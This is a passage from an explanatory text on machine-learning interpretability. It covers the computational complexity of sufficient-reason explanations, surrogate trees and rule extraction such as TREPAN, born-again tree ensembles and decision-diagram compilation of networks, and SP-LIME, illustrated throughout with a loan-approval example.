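Greedy deletion also works for the whole model. The algorithm cannot drop c, because two applicants with an income and no clean record get different decisions if only one has a guarantor. It cannot drop b, because two applicants with an income and no guarantor get different decisions if only one has a clean record. These counterexamples exist whichever feature the algorithm tests first, so every order leads to {a, b, c}, whereas for one input the result depended on the order. The tests can also run in parallel, unlike those for a single input.

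### Using cost to compare models

People often say that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues turned this into a mathematical claim in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They choose a question about a model, such as "what is the smallest sufficient reason for this output?", and compare how hard it is to answer for different kinds of model. One kind is more interpretable than another with respect to that question if the question is in a lower complexity class for it.

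A complexity class groups problems by the resources needed to solve them as the input grows. The relevant classes are:

- **P**: an algorithm can solve the problem in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³ ("polynomial time").
- **NP**: if the answer is yes, there is a short proof of it that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take much longer.
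- **coNP**: if the answer is no, there is such a proof. "Is this set of features sufficient?" is a typical example, since one counterexample proves that it isn't.
- **Σ₂ᵖ**: the problem has the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" The class **Π₂ᵖ** has the mirror-image form, "is there a response to every choice?"
- **#P**: the task is to count the solutions, not merely to determine whether there are any.

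A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for the whole class.

Barceló and colleagues studied explanations of single outputs and suggested extending the approach to whole models. Bassan and co-authors did so for three kinds of model. The linear classifiers add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The trees are free binary decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees in which branches may rejoin but no path asks about the same feature twice. The networks have hidden units of the form max(s, 0). All features are yes/no. The table combines their results with earlier ones:

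| Question | Linear, one input | Linear, whole model | Tree, one input | Tree, whole model | Network, one input | Network, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | coNP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | P | coNP-complete | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | P | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
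| Is this feature necessary? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How often does fixing this set preserve the output? | #P-complete | #P-complete | P | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a single input, a feature is redundant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason and necessary if it belongs to all of them. The second row shows how hard it is to find a smallest sufficient set. In linear classifiers, this is harder for the whole model than for one input, while the reverse is true in trees and networks.

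### Linear classifiers: easy for one input, hard for the whole model

For one input, each feature adds a known amount to the total. An algorithm can check whether a set of features is sufficient by giving every other feature its least favourable value and seeing whether the total stays on the same side of the threshold. It can find a smallest sufficient set by adding features in order of their contribution to the output, largest first, until the set is sufficient.

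For the whole model, the same check has to succeed for every combination of values of the fixed features. Suppose a bank gives 4 points for an income, 7 for a clean record, 9 for a guarantor and half a point for living in a certain district, and it approves applicants who reach 13¼ points. An applicant with only an income and a guarantor has 13 points, so approval depends on the district. If the threshold is 12¼ instead, the district never affects the decision. The other features add up to 0, 4, 7, 9, 11, 13, 16 or 20, and an extra half point doesn't bring any total below 12¼ up to the threshold.

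The postcode therefore matters exactly when some of the numbers 4, 7 and 9 add up to the whole number just below the threshold. The Subset Sum problem asks whether some numbers in a list add up to a given target, and it is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues used this construction to prove that checking a globally sufficient set is coNP-complete. Three features give only eight combinations to check, but 60 give more than a quintillion.

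This hardness depends on the weights being large or very precise. Barceló and colleagues show that when the weights are whole numbers of modest size, an algorithm can count in polynomial time how many inputs a linear classifier accepts once some features are fixed. Two such counts, one with a feature present and one with it absent, are enough to test whether that feature is redundant. A weight always pushes the total in the same direction, so if the counts are equal, the feature never changes the classifier's decision. A bank with an ordinary points-based scorecard could therefore run this test quickly.

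The hardness also depends on the features being discrete. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied generalised additive models, which compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results. A linear classifier is the simplest case. If the functions are smooth and the inputs continuous, testing for redundancy takes polynomial time. In the bank's scoring system, for example, if an applicant could have any fraction of an income, a clean record and a guarantor, the total could take any value from 0 to 20. For any threshold in that range, some applicants would fall just short, and the extra half point would change the decision. The 2024 paper stated that its hardness results for linear classifiers carry over to continuous inputs, but the 2025 result contradicts this for redundancy. When each function is itself a neural network, the test remains coNP-complete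 even for continuous inputs.

### Trees and networks: the opposite pattern

In a tree, it is easy to check whether a set is sufficient for one input. The algorithm finds every leaf that an input with those fixed values could reach and checks whether they all give the same output. But there are exponentially many sets to choose from, and finding the smallest sufficient one is NP-complete.

To check whether a set of features is globally sufficient for the whole tree, the algorithm compares pairs of leaves. The set is not sufficient if two paths give the same answers to any questions they share about its features but end in different outputs. In the loan tree, the paths "sufficient income, no clean record, guarantor" and "sufficient income, no clean record, no guarantor" have the same answers about income and record, but one ends in approval and the other in refusal, so {a, b} is not globally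 sufficient. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about half a million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Because the minimal set is unique, greedy deletion finds the smallest sufficient set by running this check once per feature.

In a network, even checking one set for one input is coNP-complete, because the algorithm may have to consider every setting of the remaining features. Finding the smallest set also requires searching through the possible sets, which makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For the whole model, the smallest set is unique, so the algorithm doesn't have to search through sets. It can test each feature separately with a solver, so a network with 100 features needs 100 tests.

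For trees and networks, the whole-model problem is easier than the single-input problem only if the user wants the smallest reason for the input. If any minimal reason will do, greedy deletion finds one with one check per feature, just as it does for the whole model, and in a tree both tasks take polynomial time. The whole-model problem is easier in the first case because the whole model has only one minimal set, which is therefore also the smallest.

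For networks, each test can also be harder in practice. A counterexample for the whole model is a pair of inputs, rather than one input whose output differs from that of a given input, so the solver has to represent the network twice. It also cannot restrict the search to the neighbourhood of one input, as several methods for larger networks do.

An algorithm can check whether a feature is necessary for one output by changing that feature and running the model again. A globally necessary feature must be necessary for every input, so for a network the algorithm may have to search all inputs. Such features are rare. Even income is not globally necessary in the loan network, because the network refuses an applicant with neither a clean record nor a guarantor, with or without income.

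### What the minimal set leaves out

The globally sufficient set is unique partly because it contains so little information. It lists the features that matter, but not how they combine. Of the 256 possible ways to assign approval or refusal to the eight combinations of three yes/no features, 218 have {a, b, c} as their minimal globally sufficient set. These include "a and (b or c)", "at least two of the three" and "a or b or c", which would approve very different groups of applicants. The set is therefore a model-level explanation but not a behavioural account, since nobody could use it to predict a decision. Networks A and B also have the same set, so it does not reveal their internal structure.

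The sufficient reasons for single outputs contain more information than the globally sufficient set. The reasons {a, b} and {a, c}, together with the values of those features, are enough to reconstruct when the network approves an applicant. The globally sufficient set merges all the minimal reasons for all inputs into one list of features, so it doesn't show which features can replace each other.

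Other definitions of a global explanation keep this information. *Why this and not that?* (2025) distinguishes a conditional sense of "global", in which an explanation applies to any input that satisfies it, from a categorical sense, in which it explains the whole classifier. The rule "income and a clean record guarantee approval" is global in the conditional sense. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) likewise uses "global sufficient reason" for a formula that guarantees a class whenever an input satisfies it. One class can have many such formulas, so the explanation is no longer unique, and according to the paper, their complexity had not yet been studied systematically.

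In a trained network, the minimal set may also include every feature, because a single exception among all possible inputs makes a feature non-redundant, and training rarely sets a feature's influence to exactly zero. Even when an algorithm proves that the postcode is redundant, the bank may still treat districts differently, since approval rates will be higher in a district where guarantors are much more common.

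The difficulty of computing an explanation also doesn't measure how well people will understand it. A decision tree with a million leaves can be analysed quickly, because the time needed is polynomial in the size of the tree, but nobody could read it. In the whole-model columns of the table, linear classifiers and neural networks differ only in the row for necessity, yet few people would conclude that a points system with 20 weights is about as hard to understand as a deep network. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the definitive notion of interpretability, and they point out that the ranking depends on the question. For example, finding smallest sufficient reasons for one input is computationally easier for linear classifiers than for trees, but counting is easier for trees.

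The classes also describe the worst case, so a problem can be complete for a hard class even if most examples that arise in practice are manageable. Barceló and co-authors suggest that a finer analysis could identify what makes a particular kind of model hard to explain. They began with depth, and showed that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 when the question is how few features one must change to alter an output. This result relies on a further complexity assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights.

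### Sets that are almost sufficient

One way to get shorter lists is to require only that the output usually stays the same. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, analyse this version. Draw an input x from a distribution D, then draw a second input z from the same distribution among those that agree with x on S. The score of S is the probability that both get the same output:

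v(S) = P(f(z) = f(x))

The set qualifies if its score is at least some threshold δ. For the loan network, with all 16 applicants equally likely, the scores are:

| Fixed features | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.531 |
| a | 0.813 |
| b and c | 0.625 |
| a and b | 0.875 |
| a and c | 0.875 |
| a, b and c | 1 |

If δ is 0.85, both {a, b} and {a, c} are minimal, so the answer is no longer unique. Bassan and co-authors prove that the number of minimal sets can be exponential. The uniqueness theorem therefore holds only for the strictest version of the question.

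Greedy deletion still works because adding a feature to S never lowers its global score, so once no single feature can be removed, no larger group can be either. For a single input, greedy deletion may stop at a set from which no single feature can be removed but two together could, because fixing an extra feature can make the observed output less likely. For example, suppose an approved applicant has an income and a guarantor but no clean record. A random applicant has a 3/8 chance of approval, but fixing the lack of a clean record lowers that chance to 1/4.

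This difference greatly affects how hard the sets are to compute. If D is a fixed dataset and the model runs in polynomial time, an algorithm can find a minimal set for the whole model in polynomial time, but the same task is NP-hard for a single output of a neural network. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm can find a set for the whole model whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For a single output, no such guarantee is possible unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one record.

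These fast algorithms guarantee their results only for the dataset. In the bank branch described earlier, the applicants with a guarantor are exactly those from the postcode district, so {a, b, d} scores 1 on that branch's files, just like {a, b, c}. The algorithm could return either set, and one of them wrongly includes the postcode. The slower test over all possible inputs avoids this error.

### What the hardness results rest on

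The completeness results in the table are proved unconditionally. To conclude that no fast algorithm exists, we must assume that P differs from NP, which is still unproved. For neural networks, showing that the one-input and whole-model tasks differ in difficulty requires a stronger assumption, that NP differs from coNP. If those two classes were equal, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ would also be equal, and the two tasks would be equally hard.

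The blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives two main reasons to believe that P differs from NP. First, nobody has found a fast algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, though many people have looked. Second, such an algorithm would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Neither reason is a proof, and the first now looks weaker because in October 2026 AI systems refuted several other hardness conjectures that had rested on similar evidence.

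One of these was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition in the formula has three variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. This exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, but the running time is still far from polynomial.

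The refutation leaves the completeness results intact. It also does not speed up Subset Sum, the problem behind the hardness of linear classifiers, because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. The best algorithms for Subset Sum still take about 2^(n/2) steps. However, the refutation removes a common justification for saying that a problem requires exponential time. The 2024 paper states that finding the smallest reason for one output of a network "necessitates an exponentially large number of verification queries". Completeness alone does not imply this, because if P differs from NP, it rules out polynomial time but the running time could still lie anywhere between polynomial and exponential.

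## Trees and rule sets that reproduce a model's answers

A surrogate tree or rule set can predict individual decisions, which a list of important features cannot, because it also specifies how the features combine. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, divided the methods for extracting surrogates from neural networks into three groups, which *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) describes as follows. Pedagogical methods run the model on many inputs and learn from its outputs. Decompositional methods derive rules from the model's weights and units. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches or differ from both. A pedagogical method needs only black-box access, so it works on almost any model.

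### How TREPAN grows a tree

An algorithm that learns a decision tree from data runs short of examples as it works downwards. Each test divides the examples among the branches, so the tests near the bottom rest on very few. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, saw that this need not happen when the aim is to imitate a network, because the network can label as many new inputs as the algorithm likes. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works like this:

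1. **Label the data.** TREPAN runs the network on the training examples and replaces the true labels with the network's outputs.
2. **Sample at each node.** Before choosing a test, it makes up new inputs until it has at least 1,000 examples for that node. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, but respects the tests on the path to the node. In the loan example, every applicant it makes up for the "sufficient income" branch has an income.
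3. **Choose a test.** It finds the single-feature test that best separates the network's outputs, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N test, which is true if at least m of n conditions hold. Each extension adds a condition and either keeps m or raises it by one.
4. **Grow the most promising node first.** The priority of a node n is reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at n and fidelity(n) is the tree's current fidelity on them.
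5. **Stop.** A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same output. Growth also ends when the tree has 15 internal nodes, meaning nodes that contain a test.

M-of-N tests can shorten a tree. The earlier tree for the loan network had three tests, but a tree that checks "sufficient income" and then "at least 1 of {clean record, guarantor}" gives the same answers with two.

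To illustrate the priorities with the loan network, suppose all 16 applicants are equally likely and the tree has only the income test. The branch for applicants without an income has a fidelity of 1, so its priority is 0. The other branch receives half the applicants, and its answer, "approve", matches the network's for three quarters of them, so its priority is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The priorities of all the leaves add up to the tree's disagreement with the network, so TREPAN always expands the leaf that contributes most to that disagreement.

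Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most 40 hidden units, and compared its trees with those that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data:

| Task | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
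| Promoters in DNA | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The trees are small partly because they were limited to 15 nodes, and one node can hold several conditions. The ten nodes in the tree for protein-coding DNA contain 36 conditions, still far fewer than the 155 in the C4.5 tree. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not test whether people understood the trees.

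On the promoter task, the surrogate tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the test examples, and the tree was 3 points less accurate. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the examples. The tree's answers on those examples are improvements if it is used for prediction, but errors if it is used to explain the network.

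### Surrogates today

Many current surrogates take less work to build than TREPAN's. State and colleagues' example code uses the network to label its own training data, then fits a tree of depth 3 to those labels with a standard library, without generating any new inputs. Ming and colleagues sample inputs as TREPAN does, but produce a list of if-then rules. The list can run to a few hundred rules, so they filter it and display it as an interactive matrix. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that solvers built to find optimal trees from data could also find optimal surrogates if the model's outputs replace the true labels.

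Surrogates still have to trade size against fidelity. Ming and colleagues describe a choice between a small surrogate that approximates the model badly and a faithful one that is too large to understand, such as a tree with over 100 nodes. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fitted ordinary decision trees to networks around single inputs, fidelity fell sharply as the networks became more complex. They attribute this to the trees testing one feature at a time, which divides the input space into boxes that fit curved boundaries poorly. A tree for the whole model has to fit many more such boundaries.

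Language models can now also build surrogates. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) compares a language model's surrogates for 32 clinical models with an analyst's. The language model typically needed 16 minutes and 12 calls to a calculation tool. Its surrogates were more faithful than the analyst's for 28 of the 32 models, as measured by R². Their average error in the clinical model's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted risk p, was 0.126, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's. At a risk of 50%, an error of 0.126 is about 3 percentage points. Neural networks were the hardest to approximate, with an average error of 0.269, but their R² was still at least 0.923. These figures measure agreement on probabilities, so they are not comparable with TREPAN's percentages.

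### What a high fidelity score can hide

The one-test tree "approve if the applicant has a sufficient income" agrees with the loan network on 14 of the 16 possible applicants. It errs only by approving the two who have a sufficient income but neither a clean record nor a guarantor. Yet it leaves out half the rule, the requirement for a clean record or a guarantor.

The same tree looks almost perfect with a different mix of applicants. Suppose half of all applicants have an income, 80% have a clean record and 80% have a guarantor, all independently of one another. Only 4% of those with an income lack both a clean record and a guarantor, so the tree's fidelity is 98%. Among applicants with an income, 96% get the same output, which is above TREPAN's 95% threshold, so with enough samples TREPAN would turn that branch into a leaf.

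Suppose the bank starts advertising to young people, who often have neither a credit history nor a guarantor. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) has a theorem about such changes. Let the explanation be wrong for everyone in a rare group A and right for everyone else, and let A make up a share p of the old distribution. If a share λ of the new distribution comes from A and the rest is distributed as before, the explanation's error rate rises from p to (1 − λ)p + λ. In the loan example p is 2%, so if λ is 20%, the error rate rises to 21.6%, although the network has not changed. The paper concludes that no single simplified explanation stays faithful under every distribution. This holds for any explanation that is wrong about even one possible input.

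The sampling method affects which errors a surrogate is likely to contain. At the bank branch described earlier, the applicants with a guarantor were exactly those from the postcode district, so a surrogate could mistake one feature for the other. TREPAN samples each feature separately, so it would generate some applicants who have a guarantor but live outside the district. The network would classify them like other applicants with a guarantor, which would show that the postcode is irrelevant. Ming and colleagues instead estimate how the features occur together. This gives more realistic inputs, but it would tend to preserve the coincidence and therefore the surrogate's mistake.

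Fidelity also varies between parts of a real dataset. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's fidelity, measured by R², was about 0.65 in that range but only 0.289 among the poorest 10%. It was also about 0.65 among the richest 10%, but there the surrogate predicted actual prices better than the network did, the reverse of the result in the middle range.

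In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and measured how well the networks predicted the type of the next closing bracket. The networks were nearly perfect even on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had not appeared in training.

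A transformer uses attention to determine which earlier positions are relevant to the current one. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that the second layer compares to do this. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions in nearly 100% of cases with familiar patterns. On new patterns its predictions differed considerably, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the network. The simplified vectors seem to capture coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth is odd or even, and to lose finer ones that matter in harder cases.

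Another simplification let each position attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. It matched the network except on sequences nested more than ten deep, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. In another experiment, simplified versions of transformers trained on Java code agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages than on Java. For one component that appears to copy earlier words, agreement on repeated words fell from 75% on Java to as little as 61% on other languages.

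The simplified models in these experiments kept the rest of the network unchanged and still diverged from the original network on new inputs. The experiments did not involve trees, but a tree fitted only to outputs shares no parts with the network, so there is even less reason to expect the two to agree outside the tested distribution.

### One tree for a whole forest

An exact surrogate avoids the problem because it gives the model's output for every possible input, so its fidelity is 1 under any distribution. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to construct the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer as a random forest's vote.

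Every test in a forest compares a feature with a threshold. Together the thresholds cut the input space into boxes, and within a box no tree changes its answer, so the vote is constant. The task is then to separate the boxes with different votes using as few tests as possible. For a region R made up of boxes, the smallest possible depth is

Φ(R) = 0 if all boxes in R have the same vote, and otherwise

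Φ(R) = the minimum, over all thresholds that divide R, of 1 + max(Φ(left part), Φ(right part))

The algorithm works through this recursion, stores the result for each region and skips thresholds that cannot improve on the best depth found so far. These shortcuts are necessary because even five features with nine thresholds each give 100,000 boxes and about 500 million regions.

Vidal and colleagues applied the method to forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. They also tried minimising the number of leaves instead of the depth:

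| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Pulsar signals (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Average of six datasets | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

An exact tree can be smaller than the forest, as with the pulsar data, but on average it was several times larger. Many of its branches cover combinations of values that never occur in the training data. Pruning removes every test that has no training example on one of its sides. This barely changed the average accuracy on new data, from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest. It can differ only in regions with no training examples. A doctor who wants to know how the forest treats ordinary patients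 therefore loses little, but an auditor looking for strange behaviour on unusual inputs would need the removed branches.

Exactness also takes computing time. Finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a forest, although Vidal and Ferry note that two trees can be compared in polynomial time. For the breast cancer forests, minimising depth took 39 seconds on average and minimising leaves took 23 minutes. A faster version still guarantees exact agreement but not the smallest tree, and its trees were about a fifth larger. *PACE* (2026), a paper on compressing ensembles, warns that an exact tree may remain very large in practice. Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring exact agreement only on plausible inputs.

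### Networks compiled into decision diagrams

Some neural networks also have exact symbolic equivalents that a computer can construct. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, work with networks whose inputs are 0 or 1 and whose units apply a threshold, as in the two loan networks. The weights can be any numbers. Each unit then computes a logical formula. For example, a unit that passes on 1 when

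1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

computes "A or B" if C is 0, and "A and B" if C is 1.

The method first turns each unit into a decision diagram, a tree whose branches may rejoin. It then connects the diagrams the way the units are connected and compiles the resulting circuit into a single diagram for the whole network. In the worst case, a unit with n inputs needs a diagram of about 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the weights and threshold add up to W, about n × W nodes are enough.

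Shi and colleagues took a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels, with 98.74% accuracy, and compiled it into a diagram. The diagram had 5,900 nodes, far too many to read but few enough for fast calculations. They used it to find that three white pixels were enough for the network to classify one image as a zero, whatever the other 253 pixels were. They then filled in those 253 pixels so that the image looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero.

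They also compared two networks trained to distinguish ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. On average over all possible images, it took 11.77 pixel changes to alter the first network's output but only 3.62 to alter the second's. A test set could not have established these averages, because there are 2^256 possible images.

The digit networks were manageable partly because each of their first units takes input from only a small patch of the image. A single unit connected to all 256 pixels was harder to compile. Shi and colleagues rounded its weights, and with two digits of precision it still distinguished zeros from ones with 98.6% accuracy. With five digits, the compilation ran out of memory in all ten attempts. A diagram compiled from rounded weights is exact only for the rounded unit, so a bank that wanted an exact diagram of its model would have to use the rounded model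 itself.

*Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) obtains smaller binary decision diagrams for units whose weighted sum never comes close to the threshold. The bound on the diagram's size no longer grows exponentially with the number of inputs, n, but the construction still goes through all 2^n combinations of input values.

### Explanations from a tree that nobody builds

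Explaining one decision requires only one path through a surrogate tree. A complete tree with 30 tests on every path has about a billion leaves, but a single path has only 30 tests. The algorithm in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) therefore builds only the path that the input follows. It chooses each test by a fixed criterion that depends only on the model and the earlier tests on the path, so the explanations of different inputs all belong to the same tree.

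The algorithm chooses features by noise sensitivity, which is how often the output changes when each feature of a random input is redrawn at random with probability p. At each step it picks the feature whose fixing lowers this rate the most on average, fixes it at its value in the input being explained, and repeats. The features on the finished path are the explanation if a sample confirms that they nearly always determine the output.

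Noise sensitivity can find features that the Anchors method misses. Suppose a model with many features outputs the "exclusive or" of just two of them. Fixing either one alone leaves the output at 50:50, as does fixing an irrelevant feature, so Anchors has no basis for choosing which to add first and may add all the irrelevant ones. With p = 0.1, the model's noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers it to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant one has no effect.

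In the loan network, income has the largest effect on noise sensitivity, and the record and the guarantor tie for second. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the record, all its explanations follow the loan tree described earlier. Any two applicants with an income then share the first two tests, and their paths separate at the first test they answer differently. Separate sufficient reasons do not share a structure like this, because one approval might be explained by {a, b} and a very similar one by {a, c}.

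Blanc and colleagues prove that the explanations are short and precise for most inputs if the model's outputs typically have short sufficient reasons. They assume yes/no features and equally likely inputs, so the guarantee need not hold for a bank's real applicants. The bound on explanation length is also very loose. It grows with roughly the 30th power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate, and at an error rate of 10% it exceeds the number of features in any dataset. The paper contains no experiments to show how long the explanations are in practice.

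### Many exact trees for one function

Even an exact surrogate does not show how the model computes its outputs. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) examines trees that differ in structure but give the same output for every input. Such trees are common among the near-optimal trees for a dataset. The paper's method removes the duplicates and reduces each remaining tree to its smallest equivalent form. In many small ensembles built with AdaBoost, a method that combines simple trees, this cut the number of leaves by more than 15% without changing any prediction.

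More than one tree can tie for the smallest that reproduces a model's answers exactly. For the loan network, a tree that tests income, then the record, then the guarantor has four leaves, and so does one that tests income, then the guarantor, then the record. A tree that starts with the record is also exact but needs five leaves. There is no basis in the network's outputs for preferring one of the two smallest trees over the other.

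Shi and colleagues first build a circuit with one part for each unit, connected as in the network. The circuit would be "a and (b or c)" for network A and "(a and b) or (a and c)" for network B, so each circuit still describes its network's structure. Compiling the circuit into the final diagram can lose this structure. If the features have a fixed order, each function has only one smallest ordered diagram, so both networks would end up with the same one because they compute the same function. An engineer could use that diagram to prove that the postcode never affects a decision, but not to find out which hidden unit to change.

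### Training an interpretable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should train an interpretable model rather than explain a black box afterwards. She objected to approximate surrogates because, in Vidal and Ferry's summary, these add another layer of opacity and potential error. An exact surrogate avoids this problem, but if it is small enough to read, there is little reason to keep the original model.

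Rudin's proposal requires an interpretable model that is accurate enough. One often exists, because many datasets allow a large number of models with nearly the same accuracy. McTavish, Rudin and colleagues write that simple models are most likely to compete with black boxes on such datasets.

The main reply is that interpretable models can be less accurate. Ming and colleagues wrote in 2018, before Rudin's paper, that such models rarely match the best performance, whereas a surrogate leaves the original model's performance unchanged. They mention a medical project that chose logistic regression over a clearly better neural network because the experts considered an opaque model too risky for real patients. In TREPAN's results, the C4.5 trees were also 3 to 13.5 points less accurate than the networks. But C4.5 chooses its tests greedily, and newer solvers can find optimal trees, so the gap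 may now be smaller on data of this kind.

Another reply questions whether simple models are always easier to understand. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) calls a model's complexity an often misleading proxy for its interpretability. This is a weak defence of surrogates, however, because surrogates also depend on simple models being easier to understand. A stronger defence is that the person who needs the explanation often cannot choose the model. For example, an outside auditor who can only submit applications to a bank's network cannot replace it.

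Where developers have a choice, Rudin's argument is strong for tabular data, and extraction can help them act on it. The pruned trees of Vidal and colleagues had about 33 leaves and were almost exactly as accurate as the forests. A bank could use such a tree in place of the forest, and its explanations would be exact because they would describe the model making the decisions.

Vidal and Ferry also describe hybrid models, in which simple rules handle some inputs and a black box handles the rest. In the loan example, a rule that refuses any applicant without sufficient income would decide eight of the 16 possible cases, so the network would need explaining only for the other eight.

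## Building rules for the whole model from single-output explanations

Some methods build rules for a whole model by explaining many single outputs and then combining the explanations, whereas TREPAN and similar methods learn a tree for the whole model directly from its outputs. A model with complicated overall behaviour may still be simple around each input, so each explanation can be short and accurate. But a set of correct explanations can leave some inputs uncovered, and combining them can introduce new errors.

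### Choosing a few explanations to show

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, selects explanations without merging them. It assumes that a user is willing to read B explanations, and it looks for the B that together show the most important features:

1. It runs LIME on every input in a dataset and records the size of the weight, W_ij, that the explanation of input i gives to feature j.
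2. It calculates each feature's overall importance, I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij), so a feature that helps to explain many outputs ranks high.
3. It repeatedly adds the explanation that most increases the total importance of the features shown so far.

Finding the best B explanations is NP-hard, but this greedy procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible total.

Suppose three loan approvals have been explained. In the first two explanations, income and record each have a weight of 1, and in the third, income and guarantor do. The importance of income is then √3 ≈ 1.73, of record √2 ≈ 1.41 and of guarantor 1. If SP-LIME can pick two explanations (B = 2), it starts with one of the first two, which covers a total importance of 3.15. It then picks the third, which adds 1, because the remaining one covers the same features as the first pick and would add nothing.

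In one experiment, people without expertise in machine learning chose between the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and a version trained without many such misleading words. The second version was less accurate on newsgroup posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on a new set of websites (69.0% against 57.3%). According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), 75% of participants chose the second, better classifier when they saw explanations of random inputs, and more did so when the inputs were selected with SP-LIME.

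The survey also points out that explaining every input first can take a long time. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network, so 1,000 images would have taken about a week. SP-LIME also leaves readers to generalise from the explanations themselves. The two loan explanations show that income, record and guarantor matter, but they don't show that an applicant with an income needs only one of the other two.

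### Collecting minimal reasons

Minimal sufficient reasons are easier to combine, because each is a rule that holds for every input it covers. Suppose the deletion algorithm explains all the approvals of the loan network, trying to delete features in the order d, c, b, a:

| Approved applicant (a, b, c) | Minimal reason |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | {a, b} |
| 1, 1, 0 | {a, b} |
| 1, 0, 1 | {a, c} |

Joining these reasons with "or" gives "(a and b) or (a and c)", which is true exactly when the network approves. The formula matches network B's structure only by coincidence, since network A has the same reasons.

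Suppose that every applicant in the bank's sample has a clean record. The last row of the table is missing, and the collected reasons give only "a and b". All the refusals in this sample are due to a lack of income, so they add the rule "no income, refuse". Both rules are always correct, but they don't cover the four possible applicants who have an income and no clean record. Adding "otherwise refuse" to cover them would wrongly refuse the two who have a guarantor.

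The deletion order matters too. If the algorithm tries to delete b before c, its explanation for approving an applicant with all three features is {a, c}. The same sample then yields the missing half of the formula.

### Merging rules

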